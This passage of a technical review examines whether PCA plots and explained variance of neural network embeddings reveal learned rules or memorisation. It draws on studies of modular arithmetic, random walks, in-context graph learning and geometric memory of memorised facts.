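The embeddings of two-layer transformers matched this structure. Numbers with even exponents formed one circle, numbers with odd exponents formed another, and 0 lay between them. He and colleagues could not find this arrangement in a four-layer transformer, and a plot of its first three components showed no circles. Yet the four-layer network was better at functions absent from its training data. Given enough examples, it solved them almost perfectly, while the two-layer network still made errors.

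The two networks also use the examples differently. The two-layer network uses an example whose x and y can be multiplied by the same number to give those in the question. For instance, it can double the answer for (3, 5) to get the answer for (6, 10). The four-layer network does the same when it has few examples, but with more it can combine several, even if none is a multiple of the question. The embeddings alone would suggest that the two-layer network learned the structure and the four-layer network memorised, which is close to the opposite of how they perform.

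He and colleagues found the missing circles by applying PCA later in the network. They kept the earlier examples fixed, fed in all 841 pairs (x, y) and analysed the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that move information between positions. One head in the second layer of the four-layer network arranged the pairs in a "circle of circles". The exponent of one number gives a position on a large circle, and the exponent of the other gives a position on a small circle at that point. A similar head exists in the first layer of the two-layer network. The circle in the four-layer network winds round twice before it closes, which He and colleagues take as a sign that its head also performs the function of the two-layer network's embedding table.

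In this experiment, plots from the right layer were a good guide to generalisation. The corresponding heads were less regular in networks that trained on fewer functions and could not solve new ones. The search of the four-layer embeddings is less conclusive, because components that explain less variance could still contain a regular arrangement.

In the two-layer network, the share of variance explained also differs widely between parts. The first two components explain about 40% of the variance for the important head in the first layer and about 20% for the one in the second. The MLP blocks appear to carry out the multiplication and division, and the first four components of their outputs explain only about 10% and 12% of the variance. He and colleagues therefore also measured the cosine similarity between whole-layer outputs for different pairs (x, y). Pairs with the same ratio y/x modulo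 29 had similar outputs, so the network had evidently computed the ratio.

Salah and Yevick found that two-layer MLPs with no embedding table learned addition modulo 53, but PCA of the last layer's weights showed no visible pattern. When they added a third layer, some pairs of components formed circles, but only when α was below 0.5 in the activation function x + αx². The three-layer networks generalised at every value of α tested.

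Salah and Yevick suggest that the two-layer networks were not nonlinear enough to produce circles. Results from McCracken and colleagues suggest another possible reason. Their one-layer networks without an embedding table used every frequency, but adding either a second hidden layer or an embedding table reduced the number to a few. There are 26 frequencies modulo 53, and if all were equally strong, two components would explain only 4% of the variance and a plot would mix many circles. Adding a layer would make circles visible by removing most of the frequencies. This explanation does not account for the role of α, and neither paper tests the two explanations against each other.

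The two-layer networks answered held-out sums correctly, but the shapeless plots would have suggested that they had memorised their training sums. However, Fourier transforms of each neuron's weights showed that some neurons had weights close to a pure wave, with a single sharp peak in the transform, while others had no regular period.

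## Tidy projections that do not show a learned rule

A high explained variance or a neat plot can appear when a network has learned no rule. PCA turns gradual change along a sequence into a smooth curve, and it can produce a perfect circle from vectors that resemble only their immediate neighbours. If a network can use only a few directions, its embeddings will be low-dimensional whatever it has learned. A researcher who looks at enough plots will also eventually find a tidy one by chance.

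### Curves from random walks

In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus a random step. PCA makes a high-dimensional walk look directed, even though its steps are independent. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* illustrates this with simulations. A 5-dimensional walk still looks random when plotted along its first two principal components, but a 500-dimensional walk moves steadily from left to right, dipping once on the way.

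Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derive the shape for a walk of n steps:

1. Random steps in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The squared distance between two points on the walk is therefore proportional to the number of steps between them, whatever the individual steps were.
2. The Gram matrix is then nearly the same for every walk. Its eigenvectors are the waves cos(πkt/n), where t is the step number and k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
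3. For a long walk, the eigenvalue of wave k is proportional to 1/k².
4. The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

This gives 61% of the variance for the first component and 15% for the second. The first component follows half a cosine wave, so it runs from one end of the plot to the other. The second follows a full wave, so it goes down and comes back. Plotted against each other, they trace a parabola, and other pairs of components give other Lissajous figures.

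For a random walk of 59 points in many dimensions, the first two components explain 76% of the variance, far more than for unrelated vectors, and the effective dimension is about 5. A random walk would also pass both shuffling tests, since its variance is concentrated and its points lie in the right order. Those tests compare the data with vectors that have no order. When each row builds on the previous one, the right comparison is a simulated random walk of the same size. The permutation test that a reader of the blog post suggested as a safeguard would only confirm that successive points are similar, which is true of every random walk.

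Real training runs look similar. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the roughly 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, over 1,500 successive steps at the start, middle and end of training. The share of variance in each component was similar to that of a random walk, except that the first component's share was larger, which suggests a steady drift in one direction. The network was learning, since it reached a validation accuracy of 71%. A parabola in a plot of training steps is therefore not evidence for or against learning.

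The parabola's turning point can still be informative. A comment on *the purposeful drunkard* reports that in several systems that develop in stages, the turning point tended to fall at the midpoint of development, even when that was far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had only a partial proof and advised treating the idea with caution.

### When smoothness affects embeddings

A random walk is only one source of smooth data. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that PCA produces oscillating components from any signals that vary smoothly in time or space, and from shifted copies of one signal. In their commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can therefore have similar principal components.

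*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works out the case of shifted copies for recordings of brain cells. Suppose every cell responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but with its own strength a and a small time shift τ. Its response is then approximately

a·z(t) + aτ·z′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the signal. PCA finds one component shaped like the bell and another shaped like its slope, which is positive and then negative. The second component looks like a separate process, but it comes entirely from the differences in timing.

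A PCA plot of a neural network can show a smooth curve because neighbouring rows of the matrix are similar. Successive checkpoints of a training run are similar because each one starts from the last. The activations for one input at successive layers of a transformer are similar because each layer adds to the output of the one before. In both cases, a researcher should expect a smooth curve even if the network has not learned a rule.

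An embedding table for arbitrary symbols has no built-in smoothness, because its initial rows are drawn independently. If the rows form a curve in counting order after training on modular addition, training must have produced or amplified it.

In word embeddings, by contrast, the smoothness can come from the text itself. Karkada and colleagues extend their analysis of months to sequences that do not wrap round, such as historical years. If similarity falls off as exp(−Δ/σ) with the distance Δ between two years, the squared distance between their embeddings is proportional to 1 − exp(−Δ/σ). When σ is large compared with the whole period, this is approximately Δ/σ. Squared distance also grows linearly in a random walk, so the components are the same waves, and the first two components' shares of the variance approach 61% and 15%. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted Lissajous curves in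 embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

These curves contain information, since a linear function of the embeddings can recover the year, and each additional wave makes the estimate more precise. The curve for months remains even when Karkada and colleagues delete every sentence that contains two months, because many other words also vary with the season. Storan and colleagues show that other symmetries work in the same way. For example, the circle of fifths from music theory appears in chord embeddings.

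A model can learn to arrange the months in a circle from how often words occur together. Word2vec's month embeddings form a circle, even though the model has no later layers that could work out which month comes five months after November. A circle of months in a language model therefore shows that the embeddings encode the order of the calendar, but not whether the model can calculate with it.

### A circle from neighbours alone

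Similarity does not even have to extend beyond the nearest neighbours. Let e₁ to e₅₉ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let the embedding of input i be eᵢ + eᵢ₊₁, taking e₆₀ to be e₁. Each embedding shares one term with each of its two neighbours and none with the rest, so the inner product is 2 for an input with itself, 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. Input 3 is therefore no more similar to 5 than to 30.

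The similarity depends only on the number of places between two inputs, so the components are again pairs of waves. The formula for cyclic similarity gives

λₖ = 2 + 2 cos(2πk/59).

The 58 eigenvalues that remain after centring add up to 59 × 2 − 4 = 114. The largest is 3.99, which occurs twice, and both of its components have frequency 1. Together these first two components explain 7.98/114 = 7.0% of the variance, and plotting them puts all 59 inputs on a perfect circle in counting order.

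Fifty-nine unrelated Gaussian vectors in 256 dimensions also have an explained variance of 7%, but their plot is a shapeless cloud. A researcher would diagnose memorisation in both cases from the explained variance alone, but would conclude from the plot alone that the first network had learned a cycle. The effective dimension differs somewhat more, at about 43 for the ring and 52 for the Gaussian vectors.

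The circle appears because perpendicular vectors already contain circles of all 29 frequencies at equal strength. The overlap between neighbours makes the circle with frequency 1 slightly stronger than the others, and PCA puts it first even though its lead over frequency 2 is less than 1%. Later layers could use the angles from this circle and add them, but they could do the same with one of the 29 circles in perpendicular vectors, so the plot shows only that neighbours overlap.

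The perfect circle is also fragile because the lead is so small. If the eᵢ were random vectors in 256 dimensions, their chance alignments would mix several frequencies. The explained variance would rise to about 10%, and the circle would usually become an irregular loop. With fewer inputs, the eigenvalues are further apart, so the circle survives more easily.

### Neighbour mixing in a language model

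Overlap between neighbours may explain a well-known result about the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words on a 4 × 4 grid and gave the model random walks over it, in which each word was adjacent on the grid to the one before. With enough text, the model learned to predict valid next words. When they averaged the model's activations for each word and applied PCA, the 16 averages formed the grid.

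These vectors come from the middle of a computation rather than the embedding table, but the inference is the same as in the PCA test for embeddings. Park and colleagues concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to match the graph, and that this let it perform the task.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation using two kinds of attention head. *Previous-token heads* copy information about the previous word into the current position. *Induction heads* look for earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Together they can solve the task by recalling pairs of words. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, so the previous-token heads also mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours.

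Arditi tested whether mixing is enough to produce a grid by taking 16 random vectors with 4,096 dimensions and adding to each the average of its neighbours. The plot changed from a shapeless cloud to a clear grid. The explained variance would also rise from about 15% to about 37%, so the mixed vectors would pass a test based on either the plot or the explained variance.

Arditi then switched off heads in the language model itself. Accuracy here is the total probability that the model gives to valid next words:

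| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Clear grid |
| 32 strongest induction heads | About 0.40 | Clear grid |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Grid disrupted |

Switching off 32 random heads instead left accuracy at about 0.85. The grid can therefore remain intact while the model loses more than half its accuracy. This does not prove that the grid is a by-product, because the same thing would happen if the induction heads normally used the grid. The toy calculation is better evidence against Park and colleagues' conclusion, since it produces the grid using only which nodes are neighbours in the graph. But it is limited, as Arditi notes, because real heads transform what they copy, and because mixing should begin with the first few words, whereas the grid becomes clear only late in the text.

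Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model does more than copy. They alternated between walks on a grid and on a ring that used the same 16 words, and found the two shapes in separate, perpendicular sets of components. They argue that local copying would have produced a single blend. However, principal components are always perpendicular, and PCA could also separate a blend into a grid and a ring if the two shapes arrange the words differently enough.

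One of their measurements also shows how little of the activations' structure a clear plot can represent. It divides the squared distances between neighbours by the overall spread of the vectors. On a ring of 16 words, a perfect circle would score 0.08 and unrelated vectors 1.07. The model scored 0.785 after 200 words, when only part of the ring was visible, and 0.828 after 1,400, when the ring was clear. By this measure, neighbours had not moved closer together, and the activations were still much more like unrelated vectors than a circle.

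Kowalyshyn and colleagues get better evidence by changing the activations. They took the average difference between activations on the grid and on the ring, and added five times this difference to activations on new ring walks. This moved the model's predictions 45% of the way towards those it makes on the grid. Random vectors of the same length and differences computed from shuffled graph labels had almost no effect. The model therefore uses information about which graph it is on. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph both contribute to its predictions.

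### Compact embeddings in networks that memorise

Explained variance can also be high because the rest of the network is constrained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the inner layers of transformers at their random initial values and trained only the input embeddings and the output layer. They measured how much variance the first ten principal components explained in these models and in fully trained transformers.

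One task had no rule to learn. It assigned a random answer from 1 to 512 to every pair of numbers from 1 to 512, so a network could only memorise. The other task in this table is addition modulo 199:

| Task and network | Result | First ten components | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation, fully trained | 81% memorised | 15.0% | 13–16% |
| Memorisation, frozen layers | 5% memorised | 27.5% | 13–16% |
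| Addition, fully trained | 100% on held-out sums | 42.0% | 10% |
| Addition, frozen layers | 100% on held-out sums | 72.9% | 10% |

The fully trained network memorised, and its embeddings were about as spread out as unrelated vectors, as the PCA test predicts. The frozen network's embeddings were nearly twice as concentrated, although it had no rule to learn and memorised far less. On addition, the two networks were equally accurate, but their scores on the PCA test differed by 31 percentage points.

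Zhong and Andreas call the cause *subspace selection*. A frozen random layer computes something useful only for inputs in certain directions, and training moves the embeddings into those directions. The explained variance of the embeddings therefore depends on the frozen layers as well as on the task. In a language model trained on simple children's stories, freezing the layers raised the share of variance explained by the first ten components from 29.5% to 43.0%, but the frozen models predicted text much worse.

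The effect did not occur when the networks had to find a value that appeared earlier in the input. On that task, the frozen network's embeddings were slightly less concentrated (31.3%) than the fully trained network's (35.5%). Researchers rarely freeze most of a network, so these experiments are more useful as a warning about comparing different architectures and training methods than as an estimate of how often the PCA test fails.

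### Polygons of memorised examples

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found that memorisation can produce a perfectly regular figure. Their networks had only two hidden dimensions, so two principal components would always explain 100% of the variance.

Each input x was a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, of which only about ten were nonzero. The network compressed the list to two numbers, h = Wx, and computed a reconstruction, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When the training set was small, the hidden vectors h of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, but the columns of W, which act as the embeddings of the 10,000 features, formed a messy scatter.

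A calculation for five examples shows how the polygon stores them. Suppose the examples have length 1 and share no active features, and their hidden vectors form a regular pentagon of radius r. When the network receives one example, it reconstructs that example with strength r², its two neighbours with strength 0.31r², and the other two with strength −0.81r². The bias b can subtract 0.31r² from every example's strength. This removes the neighbours, and ReLU removes the negative values. The correct example remains with strength 0.69r², which equals 1 if r² = 1.45.

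The same method works for any number of examples T if r² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)). For 30 examples, r² is about 46, so memorising more examples in two dimensions requires longer vectors. The pentagon has the same inner products as the circle for addition modulo 5, but here the order of the corners is arbitrary because any of the five examples could take any corner.

With several thousand training examples, the network instead represented five of the features well, arranged their embeddings in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. The points of a pentagon can therefore be either five memorised examples or five features that the network can recognise in new inputs. To tell which, a researcher has to know what each point represents and test the network on new inputs.

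Henighan and colleagues chose conditions to make the effect as clear as possible, and in some experiments they trained several networks and kept the one with the lowest training loss. Two outside researchers reproduced the main pattern. One of them, Adam Jermyn, found that the regular polygons broke down at about 100 examples, compared with about 700 in the original, and that general features appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor Henighan's team could explain the difference. The experiments show that memorised examples can form regular shapes, but not that they usually do so in larger networks.

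### Choosing among plots

Zhong and Andreas plot the first principal component against the third to show a circle in the embeddings of their frozen transformer for modular addition. This choice can be reasonable, because sorting components by variance may separate the two dimensions of a circle. But ten components form 45 pairs. If unrelated vectors had an independent 5% chance of passing a label test on each pair, at least one pair would pass 90% of the time. Choosing among layers, colourings and training runs raises the chance further.

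*The purposeful drunkard* describes this as having too much control over the extracted data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the problem to a famous neuroscience demonstration in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that researchers should treat claims about how networks work internally as statistical and causal claims, and notes that explanations can change radically with a network's random initialisation.

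The effect of searching depends on the number of inputs. For 59 inputs with shuffled labels, searching ten components instead of one raises the average best circularity from 0.14 to about 0.20, and searching ten components in each of twenty networks raises it to about 0.28, so a circularity near 1 is still convincing after an extensive search. The seven days of the week allow only three frequencies, and the best of these has an average circularity of about 0.6 on a single component, before any further search.

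A researcher who tests the chosen plot by shuffling labels has to repeat the search over components, colourings and frequencies for every shuffle. Comparing the real score with shuffled scores for the chosen pair alone would ignore the other 44 pairs.

Another safeguard is to choose the layer, components, labels and score before looking at the results, ideally in a public preregistration. A researcher who does not yet know where to look can explore a few training runs, then apply the same choices unchanged to new runs with different random seeds and report every run. Two components that explain similar amounts of variance can swap places between runs, so the researcher may need to fix a rule for choosing components instead of fixing their numbers. For example, the rule could take the two components with the highest circularity at a stated frequency. The researcher then applies the same rule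 to the shuffled labels.

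## Memorised facts that form a geometry

The polygons of Henighan and colleagues carried no information about which memorised examples were related. But a network that memorises a list of facts can also arrange its inputs to reflect real relations, including relations that are not in the list. Such networks are counterexamples to the PCA test's assumption that memorising leaves the inputs with unrelated vectors.

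The clearest cases come from networks that learn the links of a graph by predicting, from the name of one node, a node linked to it. Because the names are arbitrary, no rule determines the links outside the training set, as one does for the sums in modular addition. The training set therefore has to contain every link, and a network that gets them all right has memorised them.

### Two ways to store a ring of nodes

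One example is a ring of six nodes, numbered 0 to 5, each linked to the nodes on either side. For an input node u, the network gives every node v a score, or *logit*, and the two neighbours of u should score highest.

An *associative memory* stores the links as pairs in a weight matrix. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) defines the linear version as a trainable matrix that maps between fixed input and output embeddings. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, write its logit as

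Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), with W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ,

where Φ(u) is the embedding of u and the sum runs over all links from a to b. Suppose the six embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1. Multiplying W by Φ(0)ᵀ removes every term except those that start at node 0, which leaves Φ(1)ᵀ + Φ(5)ᵀ. Nodes 1 and 5 therefore score 1 and all the others score 0. Any other six perpendicular vectors would work equally well, because the embeddings are only keys for finding entries in W.

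A *geometric memory* stores the links in the embeddings, and its logit is Φ(u)·Φ(v). If the six nodes lie 60° apart on a circle of radius 1, neighbours score 0.5, nodes two steps apart score −0.5, and opposite nodes score −1. The training data include no pairs two or three steps apart, but the logits rank these pairs correctly by distance.

The circle's one flaw is that each node scores 1 with itself, more than with its neighbours. A third coordinate can correct this if it is 0.71 for even nodes and −0.71 for odd ones, and enters the logit with a negative sign. It then subtracts 0.5 from the logit when u and v are both even or both odd, and adds 0.5 otherwise.

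| Steps between u and v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative memory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Circle with alternating coordinate | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the alternating pattern "zigzagging" and often found it in networks with several layers. It mostly disappeared when they also trained the networks on a link from each node to itself, which makes the correction unnecessary.

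Two principal components explain 40% of the variance for the associative memory, 100% for the circle, and 67% for the circle with the alternating coordinate. A researcher using the PCA test would diagnose memorisation for the associative memory's perpendicular vectors and a learned structure for the circle, although both store the same six links.

### Finding paths in a memorised graph

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models (sequence models without attention) on *path-star graphs*, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root. One graph had about 5 × 10⁴ nodes, with 10⁴ paths of five nodes each. The networks learned every link in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they were also trained to output the whole path from the root when given its last node (the leaf). The test used the remaining leaves.

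The first node of the answer is the hardest to predict, because the network has to choose among 10⁴ paths given only the leaf. An associative memory would have to look up the node before the leaf, then the node before that, and so on back to the root, without outputting the intermediate results. Training gives no feedback on these steps, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect the difficulty of learning them to grow exponentially with path length. They support this with related results but do not prove it for their task.

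The networks learned the task anyway, with up to 100% accuracy on unseen leaves, where guessing would succeed once in 10⁴ attempts. They succeeded even when the only feedback they received on paths was about the first node. A transformer with its embeddings frozen at random values still failed after 50,000 passes through the data. Transformers also failed when given the graph in the input instead of memorising it, even if it had only two to twenty paths.

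The embeddings suggest how the trained networks find the first node of a path from its leaf. These two nodes have more similar embeddings than nodes from different paths, so the network can pick the neighbour of the root whose embedding is most similar to the leaf's. In the graph with 10⁴ paths of five nodes, the two nodes are four links apart and never occur together in a link example.

The same pattern appeared in networks that learned only the links, so the geometry does not depend on practice at finding paths. The pattern was much stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues then trained such a network to find the first node, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before getting worse. On these large graphs, path-finding worked only if the networks had learned the links in both directions.

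### A lookup would have fitted

A network might form a geometry because it lacks the capacity to store the facts in a lookup table. To test this, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used four tiny graphs: a path-star with four paths, a 4 × 4 grid, a cycle of 15 nodes, and an irregular graph in two parts. Their simplest network used the same embedding table for input and output, with one trainable matrix between them and no nonlinear step.

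When the embeddings were frozen at their random initial values and only the matrix was trained, the network still memorised every link. It must have done so associatively, because the embeddings could not change. When the embeddings were trained too, with everything else the same, the nodes formed a geometry. Transformers and Mamba models gave the same two results, so limited capacity does not explain the geometry.

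A lookup is also quick to learn. For each link from a to b, one step of gradient descent adds roughly Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ to the matrix, which is the term an associative memory needs. With 512-dimensional embeddings, the frozen networks memorised the links in two steps, while the geometry took 100 steps or more to form. Noroozizadeh and colleagues see this order, lookup first and geometry later, as a minimal case of grokking.

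The comparison somewhat favours the lookup. The two-step runs used a learning rate of 0.1, at which the geometry did not form properly. At rates of 0.01 and 0.001, the geometry took about 200 steps. In narrower networks with a rate of 0.01, the frozen runs needed about 500 steps on the path-star and the grid. The lookup is therefore very fast in wide networks trained with a high learning rate, but not always.

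The geometry is also not clearly more compact than a list of the memorised facts. On the 15-node cycle, listing the next node for each node takes 15 × log₂ 15 ≈ 59 bits, or 117 bits if the list covers both directions. Placing 15 points in a plane takes about 87 bits if each coordinate has half as many possible values as there are nodes. In addition modulo 59, a lookup table has to store 1,770 answers, while a circle needs only 59 positions. A preference for compact solutions could therefore explain the circle in modular addition, but it only weakly explains the circle in a memorised cycle.

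### Four tests for a geometry

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used several tests on the small networks because each can miss something:

| Test | Sign of a geometry | Error that they warn of |
|---|---|---|
| 3D plot | The nodes form the shape of the graph | False positive: the plot may add large-scale order that the embeddings lack |
| Cosine heatmap | Similarity falls gradually with distance in the graph | False negative: only direct neighbours may look similar although the embeddings encode the whole graph |
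| Projection onto the graph's eigenvectors | The embeddings vary mainly along the graph's slowest patterns | None stated |
| Geometric margin | The embeddings separate neighbours from other nodes almost unaided | False negative: a different rescaling might have worked |

The warning about 3D plots concerns embeddings that overlap only with their immediate neighbours, such as those that produced a perfect circle in the previous section. Most of the paper's 3D plots also use UMAP, not PCA. UMAP is a nonlinear method designed to keep nearby points together, and explained variance is not defined for its axes. The plots are therefore only indirect evidence of what a PCA plot would show.

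A cosine heatmap shows the similarity of every pair of embeddings as a coloured grid. For the transformer trained on the 15-node cycle, similarity declined gradually from each node to the opposite side of the cycle. The heatmap for an associative memory would show only a bright diagonal.

The eigenvectors of a graph are patterns of values over its nodes, and for a cycle they are the waves that PCA finds in cyclic data. The projection test measures how closely the embeddings follow each wave, much as Ding and colleagues' projections did for modular addition. A preference for slow waves is not enough, because it appears even when embeddings overlap only with their immediate neighbours. With 15 such embeddings, the fastest wave's projection is only about a ninth as large as the slowest's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore look for projections that decline more steeply from slow to fast waves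 than the graph's own eigenvalues do.

The *geometric margin* applies to the small network with one middle matrix. The calculation first restricts this matrix to stretching, shrinking or flipping the main directions of the embeddings, without connecting one direction to another. For each node, it then subtracts the highest logit of any non-neighbour from the lowest logit of any neighbour. The margin is the smallest difference across all nodes. The six-node circle with the alternating coordinate has a margin of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the keys of an associative memory lie along the coordinate axes, all its links are in the matrix entries that connect different directions. The restriction deletes those entries, so the margin is not positive.

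### The effect of the starting point

Which kind of memory forms can depend on the training settings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the small network on the 15-node cycle for 10,000 steps, varying the standard deviation (SD) of the initial embeddings and several other settings:

| SD of initial embeddings | Learning rate | Regularisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Geometry, margin 7.87 |
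| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Weaker geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | Associative memory, margin −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.0001 | Weight decay of 10 | More geometric, with zigzags |
| 1 | 0.001 | Dropout of 0.4 | More geometric, with zigzags |

A geometry can form without weight decay or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The run with a margin of 7.87 used neither.

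The runs with margins of 7.87 and −0.75 differ in both initialisation and learning rate, so the gap between the margins does not measure the effect of initialisation alone. The two unregularised runs at a learning rate of 0.0001 differ only in initialisation. Their heatmaps and projections showed a weak geometry with the smaller initial values and nearly perpendicular embeddings with the larger ones.

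One likely reason is the length of the initial vectors. In 512 dimensions, vectors have a length of about 0.45 with an SD of 0.02 and 22.6 with an SD of 1. Small updates can turn a short vector in a new direction but hardly affect a long one, so long vectors remain close to their random starting positions. PyTorch's embedding layer uses an SD of 1 by default, so a researcher who keeps this default and uses a low learning rate may find a shapeless cloud that is due more to these settings than to the data.

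### Slow patterns in the graph

To study the geometry on its own, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the middle matrix. The resulting model resembles Node2Vec, a method for embedding the nodes of a graph, and its logit can only be Φ(u)·Φ(v). They gave the model 100 dimensions, more than the number of nodes in the graphs, and trained it only on direct links, without regularisation. Even so, the embeddings of the cycle and the grid settled into two dimensions and followed the graph's leading eigenvectors, excluding the trivial one that gives every node the same value. This preference for a few leading eigenvectors is called a *spectral bias*.

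The update rule suggests how it arises. If V is the embedding matrix and η the learning rate, each step changes V by ηCV, where

C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

The matrix D⁻¹A contains the correct probabilities, which are ½ for each neighbour on a cycle, and P contains the network's predictions. If the embeddings start out long and nearly perpendicular, every node is most similar to itself, so the network predicts the input node and P is close to the identity matrix.

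On a cycle of 15 nodes, wave k therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to 2 − 2cos(2πk/15). This expression is 0.17 for the slowest wave and 3.96 for the fastest, which shrinks about 23 times as fast. As the fast waves fade, neighbouring nodes become more similar and the predictions improve. The pressure on the slowest wave reaches zero first, so it remains, and its cosine and sine form a circle.

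Slow waves also contain information about distant nodes. If a walker on the cycle can move left, move right or stay in place at each step, the matrix that counts one-step routes has eigenvalues of 2.83 for the slowest wave and 2.34 for the next, a ratio of 1.2. Counting ten-step routes raises each eigenvalue to the tenth power, which increases the ratio to 6.7. A network that keeps only the slowest wave has therefore kept the pattern that dominates long routes, even though it trained only on single links.

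Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe this account as partly empirical. It assumes that the eigenvectors stay the same throughout training, which they observed but did not prove. Very long training may also make all the embeddings collapse towards a single value.

The larger gap is that the analysis does not explain why deep networks learn a geometry when they could also form an ordinary associative memory. It covers only a network without a middle matrix, which cannot form such a memory. It also assumes long, nearly perpendicular initial embeddings, which led to an associative memory at a low learning rate in the network with a middle matrix. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) analyses facts with named relations, such as "a has relation r to b", by requiring the embeddings of a and r to add up to that of b. It gives an exact solution for shallow networks and a numerical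 one for deeper networks. But the facts again act directly on the embeddings, so this analysis does not explain why a network learns a geometry instead of an associative memory either.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the two forms of memory, because the geometries in their transformers are less orderly than those in the Node2Vec network. They leave open whether some subtler pressure, such as a preference for solutions where small weight changes hardly affect the loss, favours the geometry in deep networks.

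### Structure in random facts

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on facts that, unlike a graph, have no structure that the embeddings could reflect. Each of 4,096 subjects had one randomly assigned attribute for every relation, as a person has a birthplace and an occupation. With 16 relations, this gives 65,536 facts that a network can only memorise.

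The trained embeddings still had a clear structure. Each subject's embedding was approximately a sum of codes for its attributes, and the later layers selected the code that matched the relation in the question. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map for each relation on some subjects and tested it on others. The maps recovered the attributes almost perfectly from trained embeddings but only at chance level from frozen random ones.

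In another experiment, they drew new random facts and calculated new subject embeddings to encode them, without changing the later layers. The network answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. Its later layers had evidently learned a general method for reading the embeddings, while the facts were stored in the embedding table.

Networks with frozen embeddings could also memorise all the facts, but with 16 relations they needed at least 512 dimensions, compared with 128 for trained embeddings. Here a geometry does reduce the number of embedding dimensions needed, unlike in the sparse graphs of Noroozizadeh and colleagues.

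The two kinds of memory also fail differently when the network is too small. With trained embeddings, 78–84% of the errors gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation. At an accuracy of about 0.57, this share was 84% with trained embeddings and 39% with frozen ones.

PCA would probably miss this structure. If the codes fill 128 dimensions evenly, the first two components explain 1.6% of the variance, while random vectors of the same number and size would give about 2%. A researcher would correctly conclude that the network had memorised its data, but would be wrong to conclude that the embeddings were arbitrary.

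### A contrary result

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found that perfect memorisation often leaves no visible geometry. They trained eight-layer transformers on graphs of 60 nodes and used rank correlation to compare distances in the graph with distances between the nodes' vectors. A correlation of 1 means the two distances always have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

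| Graph | Input embeddings | Final layer | Final layer, links in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Cycle | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Three links per node | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The small-world graph starts as a ring in which each node links to its four nearest nodes, and 20% of the links are then redirected at random. Its links always ran in both directions, while the other graphs had one-way links in every column except the last.

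Reddy and colleagues argue that symmetry prevents a geometry, because a network can exchange the nodes of a symmetric graph without affecting its predictions. Their control weakens this argument. The ring with four links per node and no redirected links is as symmetric as a simple cycle, but its correlation was 0.56. Redirecting some links raised it only to about 0.65.

An explanation based on shared neighbours, which Reddy and colleagues also consider important, fits the results better. In the ring with four links per node, adjacent nodes share two neighbours, so the network must make similar predictions for them. In a one-way cycle, no two nodes have the same successor, and nothing in the training data requires any two embeddings to be similar.

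The low score for cycles may also come partly from the measure. On a one-way cycle of 60 nodes, node 1 is one step from node 0, but node 0 is 59 steps from node 1. The distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot match both. Even when links run in both directions, a perfectly regular arrangement can score low. Suppose all 60 nodes lie on a circle, each 174° from the next. Adjacent nodes are then far apart and nodes two steps apart are close together, so the rank correlation is near zero. Projections onto the graph's eigenvectors would reveal the regularity, but Reddy and colleagues used only measures based on distance.

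These explanations do not cover the one-way chain, where a simple line of points would have scored 1. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a geometry in a small transformer that learned links in only one direction, so the two papers disagree. The networks in the two papers differ in depth, size and training settings, and neither team repeated the other's experiment. It is therefore still uncertain how often memorising produces a geometry, but the frozen-embedding runs show that it can, even when a lookup would have been enough.

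### The same circle from a rule and from a list

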